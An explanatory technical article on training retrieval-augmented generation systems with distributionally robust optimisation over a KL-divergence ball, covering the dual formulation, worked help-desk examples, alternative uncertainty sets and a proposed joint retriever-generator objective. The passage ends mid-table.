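# Distributionally robust retrieval-augmented generation: training retriever and generator for the worst case within a KL-divergence ball

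## How retrieval-augmented systems meet new queries and documents, and what worst-case training offers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a query using passages from a document collection. A RAG system has two trainable parts. The retriever scores the passages in the collection against the query and selects some of them, and the generator, which is the language model, writes the answer from the query and the selected passages. Developers tune both parts on one mix of queries and documents, but the mix is different in use, and the system's accuracy can fall.

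Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of training methods aimed at that problem. Whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data, DRO minimises the largest average loss under any distribution close to the training distribution, where "close" often means within a set Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a RAG system, this would mean training the retriever and the generator for the worst distribution within that limit. Researchers have mostly worked on one part at a time, so many claims about the complete system come from derivation rather than experiment.

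### One query through the pipeline

An employee asks a company help desk, "How do I reset my VPN password?" The desk's collection holds manual pages, policy notes and old tickets. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which gave the method its name, describes one way to process such a query. Two neural networks, called encoders, turn the query and each passage into vectors, and the inner product of the two vectors is the passage's score. Because the passage vectors do not depend on the query, the system can compute them in advance and store them in an index, where it can look up the best matches quickly. Lewis and colleagues indexed Wikipedia as 21 million chunks of 100 words and used the top five or ten chunks per query in training. Their generator, the 400-million-parameter model BART, took the query and a passage joined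 into one text and produced the answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

The probability that the whole system gives a particular answer is then

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

Here x is the query, y an answer and z a passage. The retriever gives p(z|x), the probability of passage z, by applying a softmax to the passage scores, which exponentiates them and scales them to sum to one. The generator gives p(y|x,z), the probability of writing y given the query and that passage. Summing over z, called marginalisation, gives the total probability of y across all passages. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) defines the sum over the entire collection, then approximates it using only the k most probable passages, which is reasonable if nearly all the others have a probability close to zero.

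As an invented example, suppose the retriever gives probability 0.7 to the VPN manual page and 0.3 to a page about Wi-Fi passwords, and the generator writes the right answer with probability 0.9 from the first page and 0.1 from the second. Then p(y|x) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the usual training loss, −log p(y|x), is 0.42. If the retriever swapped its two probabilities, p(y|x) would drop to 0.34 and the loss would rise to 1.08, even though the generator had not changed. We therefore can't tell from a high loss on a query whether the problem is in the retriever or the generator.

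The same loss can train both parts. Lewis and colleagues minimised it over pairs of queries and answers, with no labels for which passage the retriever should have found. Guu and colleagues worked out what the retriever learns from this. One gradient step pushes the score of passage z in proportion to

r(z) = [p(y|x,z) / p(y|x) − 1] p(z|x)

which is positive only when the passage makes the correct answer likelier than the retriever's average pick does. In the example the VPN page gets +0.25 and the Wi-Fi page −0.25. In practice there is a limit on how much of the retriever moves. Changing the passage encoder makes the stored index stale, and re-encoding the collection is expensive, so Lewis and colleagues froze the passage encoder and the index and tuned only the query encoder and the generator.

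The formula above simplifies by treating passages one at a time, whereas many current systems put several into a single prompt. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2025) criticise this simplification in *Direct Retrieval-augmented Optimization*, especially for questions whose answer needs facts from several documents. They let z stand for an ordered list of documents instead. The marginal form still holds, but there are far too many possible lists to sum over, so training has to rely on sampled lists.

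### What can change at the help desk

The queries can change while the documents and the right answers stay the same. For example, if a company hires two hundred salespeople, questions about expense claims can go from rare to common. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) gives a simplified example, in which the training set is 10% reviews and 90% news, but the test set might be all reviews, all news or any mixture. A model trained to do well on average can still do badly on reviews, because they make up so little of the training set.

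The wording of queries can also change. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) study queries that contain a false belief, such as "In Michelangelo's portrait that we call the Mona Lisa, who did the painting?" The correct answer is still Leonardo, but a similarity-based retriever may fetch passages that match the mistaken premise. A help-desk user might similarly ask, "Since VPN passwords never expire, why has mine stopped working?"

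A change in the document collection can alter p(z|x) even when the retriever's parameters stay the same. Suppose an IT department rewrites its manuals, deletes some and adds five hundred pages about a new product. The softmax now runs over a different set of passages, and a new page may outscore the one that used to rank first. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) call database shift the most significant robustness challenge for RAG in their survey, *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. Their reason, that databases never stop evolving, is sensible, but they give no measurement that ranks this shift against the other kinds.

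Finally, the correct answer to the same query can change. Last month employees reset VPN passwords through the intranet; now they must use a phone app. What happens next depends on whether anyone has updated the manual. Lewis and colleagues ran a neat test of this with 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They put questions of the form "Who is the President of Peru?" to one trained system with two Wikipedia indexes:

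| Index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The answers mostly followed the index. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) lists among RAG's main benefits that an operator can update the system's knowledge by editing the collection, without retraining the generator. The test used a single question template, so it is weak evidence about messier queries. It does separate two causes of a wrong answer that look the same to the employee who gets it. Better training might help if the manual has the new procedure and the system still fails, but training the retriever can't help if the manual is out of date, because the right passage does not exist.

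In practice, these changes usually happen together. A new product brings new questions, new pages and new answers to some old questions. Distinguishing between the changes still matters for worst-case training, because the usual mathematical description of "nearby distributions" covers some of them much better than others.

### From the average case to the worst case

Let P be the nominal distribution, the one the training data represent, and let θ stand for all the trainable parameters. Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It chooses θ to minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

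min_θ (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

The loss ℓ could be the −log p(y|x) of a RAG system or the loss of a retriever or generator alone. Training to minimize the average loss weights each kind of query by its frequency. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) points out that models trained this way often lose accuracy on topics, dialects or groups of people that are scarce in the training data.

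DRO needs a measure of how far another distribution Q lies from P. The KL divergence is

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)]

that is, the average under Q of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q puts weight where P has little. Say 90% of the help desk's training queries concern accounts and 10% concern expense claims. A shift to 80/20 has a divergence of 0.04 nats, a shift to 50/50 has 0.51, and a day of nothing but expense claims has log 10, or about 2.3.

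The order of the two arguments matters. For the 50/50 mix, KL(Q‖P) is 0.51 but KL(P‖Q) is 0.37. More importantly, if Q assigns positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under P, the ratio Q/P is infinite and so is KL(Q‖P). A finite KL(Q‖P) therefore keeps Q inside the support of P, the set of outcomes with positive probability under P. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) uses KL(P‖Q) instead, because it allows distributions with a wider support than the training data have.

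With these pieces, the uncertainty set is the collection of all distributions Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. People often call it a KL ball, with P at the centre, and ρ is its radius. Training for the worst case means solving

min_θ max_{Q : KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ} E_{(x,y)∼Q}[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

In words: for each candidate θ, find the distribution in the ball that gives it the highest expected loss, and then choose the θ for which that highest loss is lowest. The inner quantity is the worst-case risk. Michel and colleagues describe the problem as a game between two players, one choosing the model and the other choosing the data distribution.

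A small example shows how the choice of θ can reverse. Suppose the radius is 0.51 and two versions of the help-desk system have the losses below. Within a category, each version has the same loss on every query.

| | Loss on account queries | Loss on expense claims | Expected loss at 90/10 | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.38 | 1.10 |
| System B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

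ERM selects A. The worst distribution in the ball is the 50/50 mix, where A does badly, so DRO selects B, even though B has a slightly higher loss on the training mix. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the surge in expense claims happens.

The main attraction of worst-case training is that the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the expected loss in use, provided the uncertainty set contains the distribution met there. Michel and colleagues state this condition clearly. A set that is too small may miss the real shift, while one that is too large may contain distributions on which no model can do well, so that training goes into cases that will never occur. They leave the radius to the experimenter. When comparing their own models, they discarded worst-case distributions whose estimated divergence exceeded log 10, a limit just large enough to allow all the weight to move onto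 any tenth of the data.

The support condition is a harder limit for RAG. Developers have only a finite sample from P, and a KL ball around that sample contains only reweightings of the recorded examples. This works well for a change in the query mix if the queries that become common were already in the sample, but it cannot add questions about a product nobody had asked about. If every training example used the same version of the document collection, no reweighting will produce a new version, however large the radius. Changes in the documents or the correct answers enter the ball only if the training data already include several collections, or the same query with different answers. These limits follow from the definition of KL divergence, so a system labeled "KL-robust" may have no protection against the shift that most concerns Ni and colleagues.

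### Where the idea came from, and how little covers whole systems

Optimisation researchers studied the worst case long before retrieval-augmented generation existed. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) starts its short history with Ben-Tal and Nemirovski in 1999. Michel and colleagues write that Delage and Ye defined uncertainty sets in 2010 by constraining moments, such as the mean, and that Ben-Tal and colleagues, and separately Hu and Hong, used divergences in 2013.

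KL is an f-divergence, which *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) defines as the average under P of f(Q/P) for a convex function f. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives KL. Sets defined by f-divergences became popular largely because the inner maximum has a tractable form.

Machine-learning researchers began using divergence sets around 2016, with work by Namkoong and Duchi, and applied them to language modelling in 2019. Sagawa and colleagues then popularised Group DRO, in which the adversary may change only the weights of predefined groups of data. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) defines a KL ball over spans of generated text for training large language models on human preferences. It credits Hu and Hong for the solution and does not include a retriever.

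In 2022, Yu and colleagues applied Group DRO to a small retriever in a method called COCO-DR. *Task-level Distributionally Robust Optimization for Large Language Model-based Dense Retrieval* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to larger retrievers trained on many datasets. Both methods reweight groups of training data, and neither trains a generator.

Shi and colleagues observe that most earlier work on RAG, robust or not, tunes either the retriever or the generator and keeps the other fixed. Six literature searches found no paper that puts a single KL ball over both components and trains them together for the worst case inside it. Such a paper may exist under different terminology, but the method is not established.

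The closest related work is *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024), which uses a set of calibration examples to compute an upper bound on a complete RAG system's risk that holds with a chosen probability. The risk might be one minus ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a reference answer. *C-RAG* also extends the bound to test distributions within a limited Hellinger distance of the calibration data (Hellinger distance is another measure of the gap between two distributions). An operator can use the result to choose settings such as the number of passages to retrieve. The procedure doesn't change the weights of the retriever or the generator, so it bounds risk under distribution shift but doesn't make the system more robust.

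Several other RAG papers use the word "robust" or the KL divergence without solving a worst-case problem. Liu and colleagues score each document by how often the generator answers correctly across a range of biased rewrites of the query, and train a reranker on those scores. Because each score is an average, good results on some kinds of bias can offset a bad failure on another. *REPLUG* (2023) trains a retriever by minimising the KL divergence between its distribution over documents and the one implied by a frozen language model's likelihoods. *ATM* (2024) adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the generator's output given good passages and its output given a list with fabrications mixed in. In both, the divergence compares two model outputs and sets no radius for how far the data may drift from the training distribution.

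A search for "DRO" and "RAG" quickly finds a method by Shi and colleagues, but their DRO stands for Direct Retrieval-augmented Optimization, not distributionally robust optimisation. The method trains a document selector and a generator jointly to maximise the marginal log-likelihood of the correct answer on the training data, rather than to perform well in the worst case. Training alternates between sampling lists of documents from the selector and updating both models on the weighted samples.

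The weights also differ from those in distributionally robust optimisation. By Bayes' rule, the ideal weight for a sampled list z is p(y|x,z) / p(y|x), which is large when the list makes the correct answer likely, whereas worst-case training gives extra weight to examples with high loss. Shi and colleagues report gains of 5% to 15% over the best baseline on standard accuracy measures across five datasets. These gains are evidence for joint training, but they don't measure performance under the worst distribution in a ball, because the method neither defines a ball nor maximises over distributions.

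## Solving the worst-case objective over a KL ball

A direct search for the worst distribution in a KL ball would cover infinitely many distributions, and training would have to repeat it after every change to the model. Hu and Hong showed in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* that searching over one positive number, the temperature λ, gives the same answer. A short formula then computes the weight of every training example from λ.

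### Reducing the search to one number

Write ℓ for the current model's loss on one example, and w = Q/P for the factor by which Q scales that example's probability. Then E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[wℓ] and KL(Q‖P) = E_P[w log w], so the unknown is now w. Hu and Hong put a price λ on divergence and solve

max over w of E_P[wℓ] − λ(E_P[w log w] − ρ), subject to E_P[w] = 1

Let μ be a second multiplier, for the requirement that w average to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives ℓ − λ(log w + 1) + μ = 0. So log w is ℓ/λ plus a constant, and rescaling to an average of one gives

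w = exp(ℓ/λ) / E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)]

The resulting distribution, Q_λ, has probabilities proportional to P × exp(ℓ/λ). If one example's loss is higher than another's by λ, its factor exp(ℓ/λ) is about 2.7 times as large.

The right value of λ follows from an identity. Writing out KL(Q‖Q_λ) and rearranging gives, for any Q with finite divergence from P,

E_Q[ℓ] = λ KL(Q‖P) + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] − λ KL(Q‖Q_λ)

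The last divergence can't be negative, and KL(Q‖P) is at most ρ inside the ball. Every Q in the ball therefore has an expected loss of at most λρ + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)]. This bound holds for any positive λ, and the lowest one is exact:

sup_{Q : KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ} E_Q[ℓ] = inf_{λ>0} { λρ + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] }

This follows from the derivative of the right-hand side with respect to λ, ρ − KL(Q_λ‖P), which is zero when Q_λ is on the edge of the ball. Both inequalities then become equalities, so Q_λ attains the bound. The right-hand side is the dual of the original problem.

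Training now minimises over θ and λ together, with no inner maximum left. Hu and Hong prove that this joint problem is convex if the loss is convex in θ. The loss of a neural retriever or generator isn't convex in θ, so training isn't guaranteed to find the best θ, but the formula for the worst case at a given θ still holds.

Hu and Hong show that if very high losses are so common under P that E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] is infinite for every λ > 0, the worst-case risk is infinite however small the radius. The average over a finite training sample is always finite, so the code will return a number even when the true worst-case risk is infinite. The loss −log p(y|x) has no upper limit, so a few enormous losses dominating a batch may be a sign of this problem.

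### Four groups of queries

Suppose that 70% of the help desk's training queries concern accounts, 20% software, 8% expenses and 2% visas, with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. The mean loss is 0.36. At λ = 1, the visa group's weight before normalising is 0.02 × e² = 0.148. The four unnormalised weights add up to 1.550, so visas get 0.148 / 1.550, or about 10% of the total. The expected loss under the new weights is 0.548, and the divergence is 0.548 − log 1.550 = 0.11.

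The same calculation at other temperatures gives:

| λ | Radius ρ | Accounts | Software | Expenses | Visas | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (ERM) | 0 | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 64% | 21% | 11% | 4% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 55% | 21% | 14% | 10% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 32% | 17% | 18% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 3.23 | 2% | 2% | 7% | 89% | 1.86 |
| 0 | 3.91 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 |

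As the radius ρ grows, all three smaller groups first gain weight from accounts, and then software and expenses lose weight to visas. From ρ = log(1/0.02), about 3.9, visas have all the weight and a larger radius changes nothing. Hu and Hong show that, in general, the best λ is zero exactly when the highest possible loss is finite and has positive probability κ, and ρ is at least log(1/κ). In a real training set of 10,000 examples, a single example may have the highest loss. The limit is then log 10,000, or about 9.2, and a developer who used a radius that large would be training on that example alone.

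### The training loop

With the dual in hand, worst-case training is ordinary minibatch training with one extra step for the weights and one for λ:

1. Draw a batch of n examples and compute their losses ℓ_i.
2. Compute the weights q_i = exp(ℓ_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/λ). Subtracting the batch's largest loss from every ℓ_i first avoids overflow and leaves the weights unchanged.
3. Update θ with the weighted gradient Σ_i q_i ∇ℓ_i.
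4. Compute the batch divergence, log n + Σ_i q_i log q_i. Raise λ if it exceeds ρ and lower λ if it falls short.

Step 3 treats the weights as constants, which still gives the exact gradient of the batch's λ log-mean-exponential. Step 4 is gradient descent on the dual. For a batch with losses 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0 at λ = 1, the weights are 11%, 11%, 14% and 64%, and the divergence is 0.35. If ρ were 0.11, step 4 would increase λ because the divergence exceeds ρ.

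A developer can also skip step 4 and keep λ fixed, which is simpler but lets the effective radius change during training. The weights depend only on ℓ/λ, so if training halves every loss in the four-group example, λ = 1 gives the weights that λ = 2 gave before, and the effective radius falls from 0.11 to 0.02. Training therefore becomes closer to ERM as the model improves. To hold the radius at 0.11, λ has to fall to 0.5.

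Michel and colleagues fixed the temperature because their adversary (the player that chooses Q) was a neural network, for which enforcing the KL limit was intractable. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* fixes ρ instead and solves the one-dimensional problem for 1/λ at each training step. Neither approach provides a way to choose ρ, and Hu and Hong concede that there may be no practical guidelines for doing so.

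### Small batches understate the worst case

With a batch of one, the single weight is always 1, so the loop is ERM for any λ. Because the logarithm is concave, minibatch estimates of λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] are too low on average, and larger batches reduce this error gradually. In the four-group example at λ = 0.5, the true value is 0.59, while the average estimate is 0.36 from batches of one and 0.40 from batches of two.

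Using batches of ten also distorts the weights. About 82% of these batches contain no visa query, and in the rest a single visa query gets most of the weight. Averaged over all batches, visa queries get about 14% of the weight instead of the 33% the formula gives. Step 4 can add to the noise because λ falls during a run of batches without a visa query, which gives the next visa query an even larger weight.

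Bigger batches are the obvious remedy, but they need more memory. Michel and colleagues instead estimated the denominator of the weights from several consecutive batches. They write that the estimate misses rare examples with large weights if it uses too few batches, and relies on losses from an older version of the model if it uses too many.

Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, change the divergence itself. For a fixed λ, their "Safe KL" gives an example the factor

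w = exp(ℓ/λ − α) / (1 + c exp(ℓ/λ − α))

where c is a small constant that the user chooses and α is one extra number, trained along with θ. An example's factor no longer depends on which other examples are in the batch, so the gradient is unbiased for the modified objective. The factor also can't exceed 1/c. A smaller c brings the objective closer to the original, but their convergence bound, which assumes convex losses, then requires more training steps. Gladin and colleagues report results competitive with specialised methods on optimal transport and several DRO problems. They did not test a retriever or a RAG system.

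### Other limits on reweighting

KL is one of several constraints that restrict the adversary to reweighting the data. Chi-square divergence averages the squared difference between Q/P and one. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps Q/P at 1/α, so the worst case is the average loss on the worst α share of examples. *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) places all three in one family, with KL and CVaR as limiting cases and chi-square between them.

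The four groups show the difference. Below, each set is just large enough for a worst-case risk of about 1.00:

| Uncertainty set | Accounts | Software | Expenses | Visas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, ρ = 0.81 | 32% | 17% | 18% | 33% |
| Chi-square, ρ = 1.89 | 4% | 37% | 38% | 21% |
| CVaR, α = 0.14 | 0% | 29% | 57% | 14% |

KL keeps much of the ordinary data and weights the most extreme group heavily. CVaR drops the easy queries entirely but can't multiply the visa share by more than about seven. Chi-square weights grow linearly with the loss, rather than exponentially as KL weights do. Zhou and Liu show that the chi-square worst case is at most the mean loss plus √(2ρ) standard deviations. In this example, the worst case equals that bound.

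The radii in the table are not comparable across rows. They are not always comparable across papers either, because Zhou and Liu include a factor of one half in the chi-square divergence, while Sahu and Wells (2026) omit it in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*.

In Group DRO, an adversary that can weight the groups freely puts all the weight on the group with the highest average loss, which gives a worst-case risk of 2.00 here. Implementations usually shift the weight gradually. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, the adversary multiplies each group's weight by exp(ηL), where L is the group's loss and η is a step size, and then renormalises. If the weights started equal, η were 1 and the losses stayed the same, visas would have 57% of the weight after one update and 82% after two, regardless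 of their 2% share of the data.

Other versions use a KL term to restrain the adversary. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) subtracts a penalty on the divergence between the group weights and a reference set of weights, so that the solution does not put all the weight on one group. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) proves that the KL dual applies unchanged when the adversary reweights whole environments (its term for different versions of the data) instead of examples.

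Group DRO requires someone to define the groups. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* notes that its KL and Wasserstein sets, unlike group methods, don't need group labels. But Group DRO prevents the adversary from singling out one strange example inside a group, which matters because real training data contain mistakes.

### Mislabelled examples have high loss

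Suppose an old ticket records the wrong answer to a VPN question. A good model gives that answer a probability of 0.7%, so its loss on the ticket is 5. At λ = 0.5, the ticket gets nearly 15,000 times the weight of a correct ticket with a loss of 0.2 (exp((5 − 0.2)/0.5)). Training would push the model harder towards the wrong answer as it got better at the real task.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows this problem in practice. The researchers trained classifiers on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with ERM, CVaR and chi-square DRO. Both DRO methods had lower test accuracy than ERM, even for the worst-off demographic group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time removing the 200 with the highest ERM loss. After that, DRO became accurate and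 stable.

Removing high-loss examples may also remove hard but correct ones, as *Contextures* (2025) acknowledges when it returns to these experiments. In a second test, which avoids this problem, Zhai and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, so those labels were certainly wrong. ERM performed slightly worse, while both DRO methods performed much worse and became unstable again.

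They did not test the KL ball. It is unlikely to do better, because its weights rise exponentially with the loss and, in the table above, it puts more weight on the most extreme group than either set they tested.

Their remedy, DORO, sorts the losses in each batch, discards the highest ε share and applies DRO to the rest. On CivilComments, a dataset of about 269,000 online comments labelled for toxicity, Zhai and colleagues report these accuracies, with 95% confidence intervals:

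| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.0 ± 0.2% | 64.6 ± 2.5% |
| CVaR | 89.1 ± 0.8% | 63.9 ± 4.4% |
| CVaR with DORO | 90.5 ± 0.7% | 68.0 ± 2.1% |
| Chi-square | 90.1 ± 0.9% | 65.6 ± 1.5% |
| Chi-square with DORO | 90.1 ± 1.1% | 67.2 ± 2.5% |

Without trimming, neither DRO method clearly beats ERM on the worst group, and both lose average accuracy. Trimming helps, although the intervals are wide. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, DRO helped even without trimming. CVaR raised worst-group accuracy from 53.9% to 66.4%, and trimming raised it further to 72.2%. The paper's claim that DORO improved on DRO's average and worst-group accuracy on every dataset is slightly too strong, because chi-square's average accuracy on CelebA fell from 83.9% to 82.2% with trimming, though the intervals overlap.

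Trimming the top 2% of losses in the four-group example would discard exactly the visa queries, which DRO was supposed to help. We can't tell a rare query from a wrong label from the loss alone. On CelebA, the best ε was 0.005 and the smallest group made up about 0.008 of the data, so ε can be close to the size of a minority group. For a RAG system, checking the highest-loss tickets by hand seems more useful than tuning ε, at least while there are few enough to read.

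Later work is divided on trimming. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adopts the filter, after finding that even a smoother form of DRO can give disproportionate weight to batches with many outliers. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that f-divergence sets, which include KL and chi-square balls, could be counterproductive when the training data are contaminated. This concern is reasonable because a ball around contaminated data includes distributions with an even higher share of bad examples. The paper proposes a different formulation and an efficient algorithm with error guarantees.

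### Queries that the training data do not contain

Under KL, the worst-case formula multiplies each example's probability by exp(ℓ/λ), which gives mislabelled tickets too much weight. It also gives no weight to queries that nobody has recorded, because their probability is zero.

If we add a fifth group to the example, made up of questions about a product that launches next month, with a loss of 5 and a training share of zero, every number in the temperature table stays the same. If the group had made up just 0.1% of the training queries, an adversary with ρ = 0.81 could have raised its share to about 19%. Including a few recorded examples of a new kind of query in the training data therefore does more to account for it than any increase in the radius.

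The limit applies only to the guarantee. A retriever trained with more weight on rare product names might also improve on names that were not in its training data. The worst-case bound does not cover those names, so any improvement would have to be measured experimentally.

Wasserstein sets remove the restriction. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least movement of probability needed to turn one into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far. An adversary limited by this distance can alter the examples themselves, for example by rewording a query or replacing an old product name with a new one. But the developer must first choose a distance between queries, which is difficult for text. "Can I expense a taxi?" and "Can I expense a taxi home?" are nearly the same string but may have opposite answers under company policy.

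Computation is the other obstacle. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, exact solutions rely on convexity assumptions that typically fail in deep learning, and common approximations are often too conservative. For language-model training, Sahu and Wells replace the Wasserstein problem with a gradient penalty, while their KL version needs only example weights.

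Two hybrids combine transport with KL, for different purposes. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) reweights the data under a KL penalty before measuring the transport distance, which lets it discount outliers. Dropping a bad 2% of the data is a divergence of only −log 0.98, or 0.02 nats. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026), which concerns planning, penalizes the adversary for both how far it moves probability and how much it reweights. But the adversary can still only redistribute probability among the n recorded scenarios, not add new ones.

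### Reversing the divergence

Swapping the arguments of KL also allows the ball to include distributions with outcomes that have zero probability under the training distribution P. For example, if Q is 90% P and 10% queries about the new product, KL(Q‖P) is infinite, but KL(P‖Q) is log(1/0.9), or about 0.11.

The new 10% of queries could be anything, because gibberish adds the same 0.11 to the divergence as realistic questions do. A ball in the reversed direction therefore needs another rule to keep the new queries plausible. Reversing the direction doesn't deal with bad labels either. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) points out that KL in this direction can't completely suppress an observed outlier, because the divergence becomes infinite if Q gives a recorded point zero weight.

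*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) proposes requiring Q to be the output distribution of a generative model, such as a diffusion model, which produces data by removing noise in steps. The model's reconstruction loss on the training data must stay below a budget. The paper proves that this loss, plus terms that don't depend on the model's parameters, is an upper bound on KL(P‖Q).

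Training then alternates between two stages. In the first, the algorithm adjusts the generative model to produce examples on which the predictor does badly, and increases a penalty whenever the reconstruction loss exceeds its limit. In the second, it trains the predictor on a dataset sampled from the generative model. Michel and colleagues also used a generative adversary, but theirs only reweighted existing training examples and stayed within the usual KL ball.

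The main experiment was on forecasting electricity data. The researchers trained on Californian records from 2023 and 2024 and tested on 14 other combinations of region and year. The average squared errors were:

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 |
| KL-DRO | 0.0288 |
| Ordinary training plus diffusion-generated data | 0.0271 |
| Michel and colleagues' method | 0.0259 |
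| Generative set with reversed KL | 0.0163 |

KL-DRO cut the error by 36% even though every test set came from a different region or year, or both, so reweighting can help beyond what its guarantee covers. Adding generated data without a worst-case objective did slightly better than KL-DRO. Some of the new method's advantage may therefore come from more varied data, though its lead over plain augmentation is large.

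The paper also tested image classification, but not text. Moving the method to RAG would be harder than just changing the generative model, because a forecasting example contains its own target, the next value in the series, while an invented help-desk query doesn't come with a correct answer or a passage that supports it. Someone would have to supply both, and a wrong answer would produce the kind of high-loss example that DRO handles badly.

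## Writing one objective for retriever and generator together

The worst-case formula over a KL ball takes a nominal distribution P and a loss for each outcome. In a RAG system, an outcome is a query x, a passage z for the generator to read, and the correct answer y. To write one objective for both components, a developer first has to decide which of the three the adversary may change, and then where to centre the ball. The second decision is awkward because the retriever determines part of P and changes during training. The formulas and training loop below are derivations that still need testing on a full system.

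### Dividing the radius between queries, passages and answers

The joint distribution factors into P(x) P(z|x) P(y|x,z), and the chain rule splits the KL divergence in the same way:

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q_x‖P_x) + E_Q[KL(Q_z|x‖P_z|x)] + E_Q[KL(Q_y|x,z‖P_y|x,z)]

The three terms measure the shifts in the query mix, in the passages given a query, and in the answers given both. Changing the earlier mix of 90% account queries and 10% expense claims to 80/20 adds 0.044 nats to the total divergence. If the probability the retriever assigns to the right passage also falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but only for expense claims, the divergence for each of those queries is 0.511 nats. This adds only 0.102 nats to the total, because expense claims make up a fifth of the queries under Q.

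With one joint radius, the adversary chooses how to divide it between the query mix and the passages. At a radius of 0.15, it could leave the query mix unchanged and use the whole radius on passages for expense-claim queries. These make up 10% of queries, so their conditional divergence could reach 1.5, and the right passage's probability could drop from 0.9 to about 0.16. If the developer instead limited the passage shift for each query to 0.15, that probability couldn't drop below about 0.70.

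Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Parametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, study a split of this kind for regression and classification. Their set gives each distinct input its own radius for changes in the response. It also limits the sum of the input distribution's divergence and the average of those radii. They prove that a single joint ball is the union of all such split sets, and warn that training against the joint ball may be too conservative. A drawback of splitting is that the developer must choose many radii, although their theory allows the radii for individual inputs to be scaled together.

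Separate radii lead to separate temperatures. Let ℓ(x,z) = −log p(y|x,z) be the generator's loss on the recorded answer when it reads passage z. For fixed temperatures, and leaving out the λρ terms, the objective has two layers:

V(x) = λ_z log E_z|x[exp(ℓ(x,z)/λ_z)]

F = λ_x log E_x[exp(V(x)/λ_x)]

The first line finds the worst passages for each query, and the second finds the worst mix of queries. If the two temperatures are equal, the two lines reduce to the formula for one joint ball. If λ_z is infinite, V(x) is the average loss over passages, and the adversary can change only the query mix.

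*Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) also gives each of several random quantities its own KL ball. Its total cost is a sum with one term per quantity, so the inner maximum separates into independent problems. A RAG loss, however, depends on the query and the passage together, so the passage problem has to sit inside the query problem.

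A radius of zero is usually sensible for the answers, except when a query has several defensible ones. Reweighting can't give a query an answer that nobody recorded, and Nguyen and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming a parametric family of responses. In a RAG system, an adversary that could choose from such a family would pick answers to which the generator gives low probability, and most of those would be wrong. The adversary can, however, reweight passages even for a query that occurs once, because the retriever's softmax gives every passage in the collection some probability.

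### Where to centre the ball

The nominal distribution of passages is the retriever's own output, p_θ(z|x), and every update to the retriever changes it. There are three obvious ways to handle this:

| Centre of the ball | What the adversary may change | When the bound holds |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded queries and answers | The query mix | The collection stays the same and the query mix stays within ρ |
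| Passages stored from an earlier retriever | The query mix and the passages | The generator receives passages within ρ of the stored ones |
| Passages from the current retriever | The query mix and the passages | The finished system receives passages within ρ of its final retriever's output |

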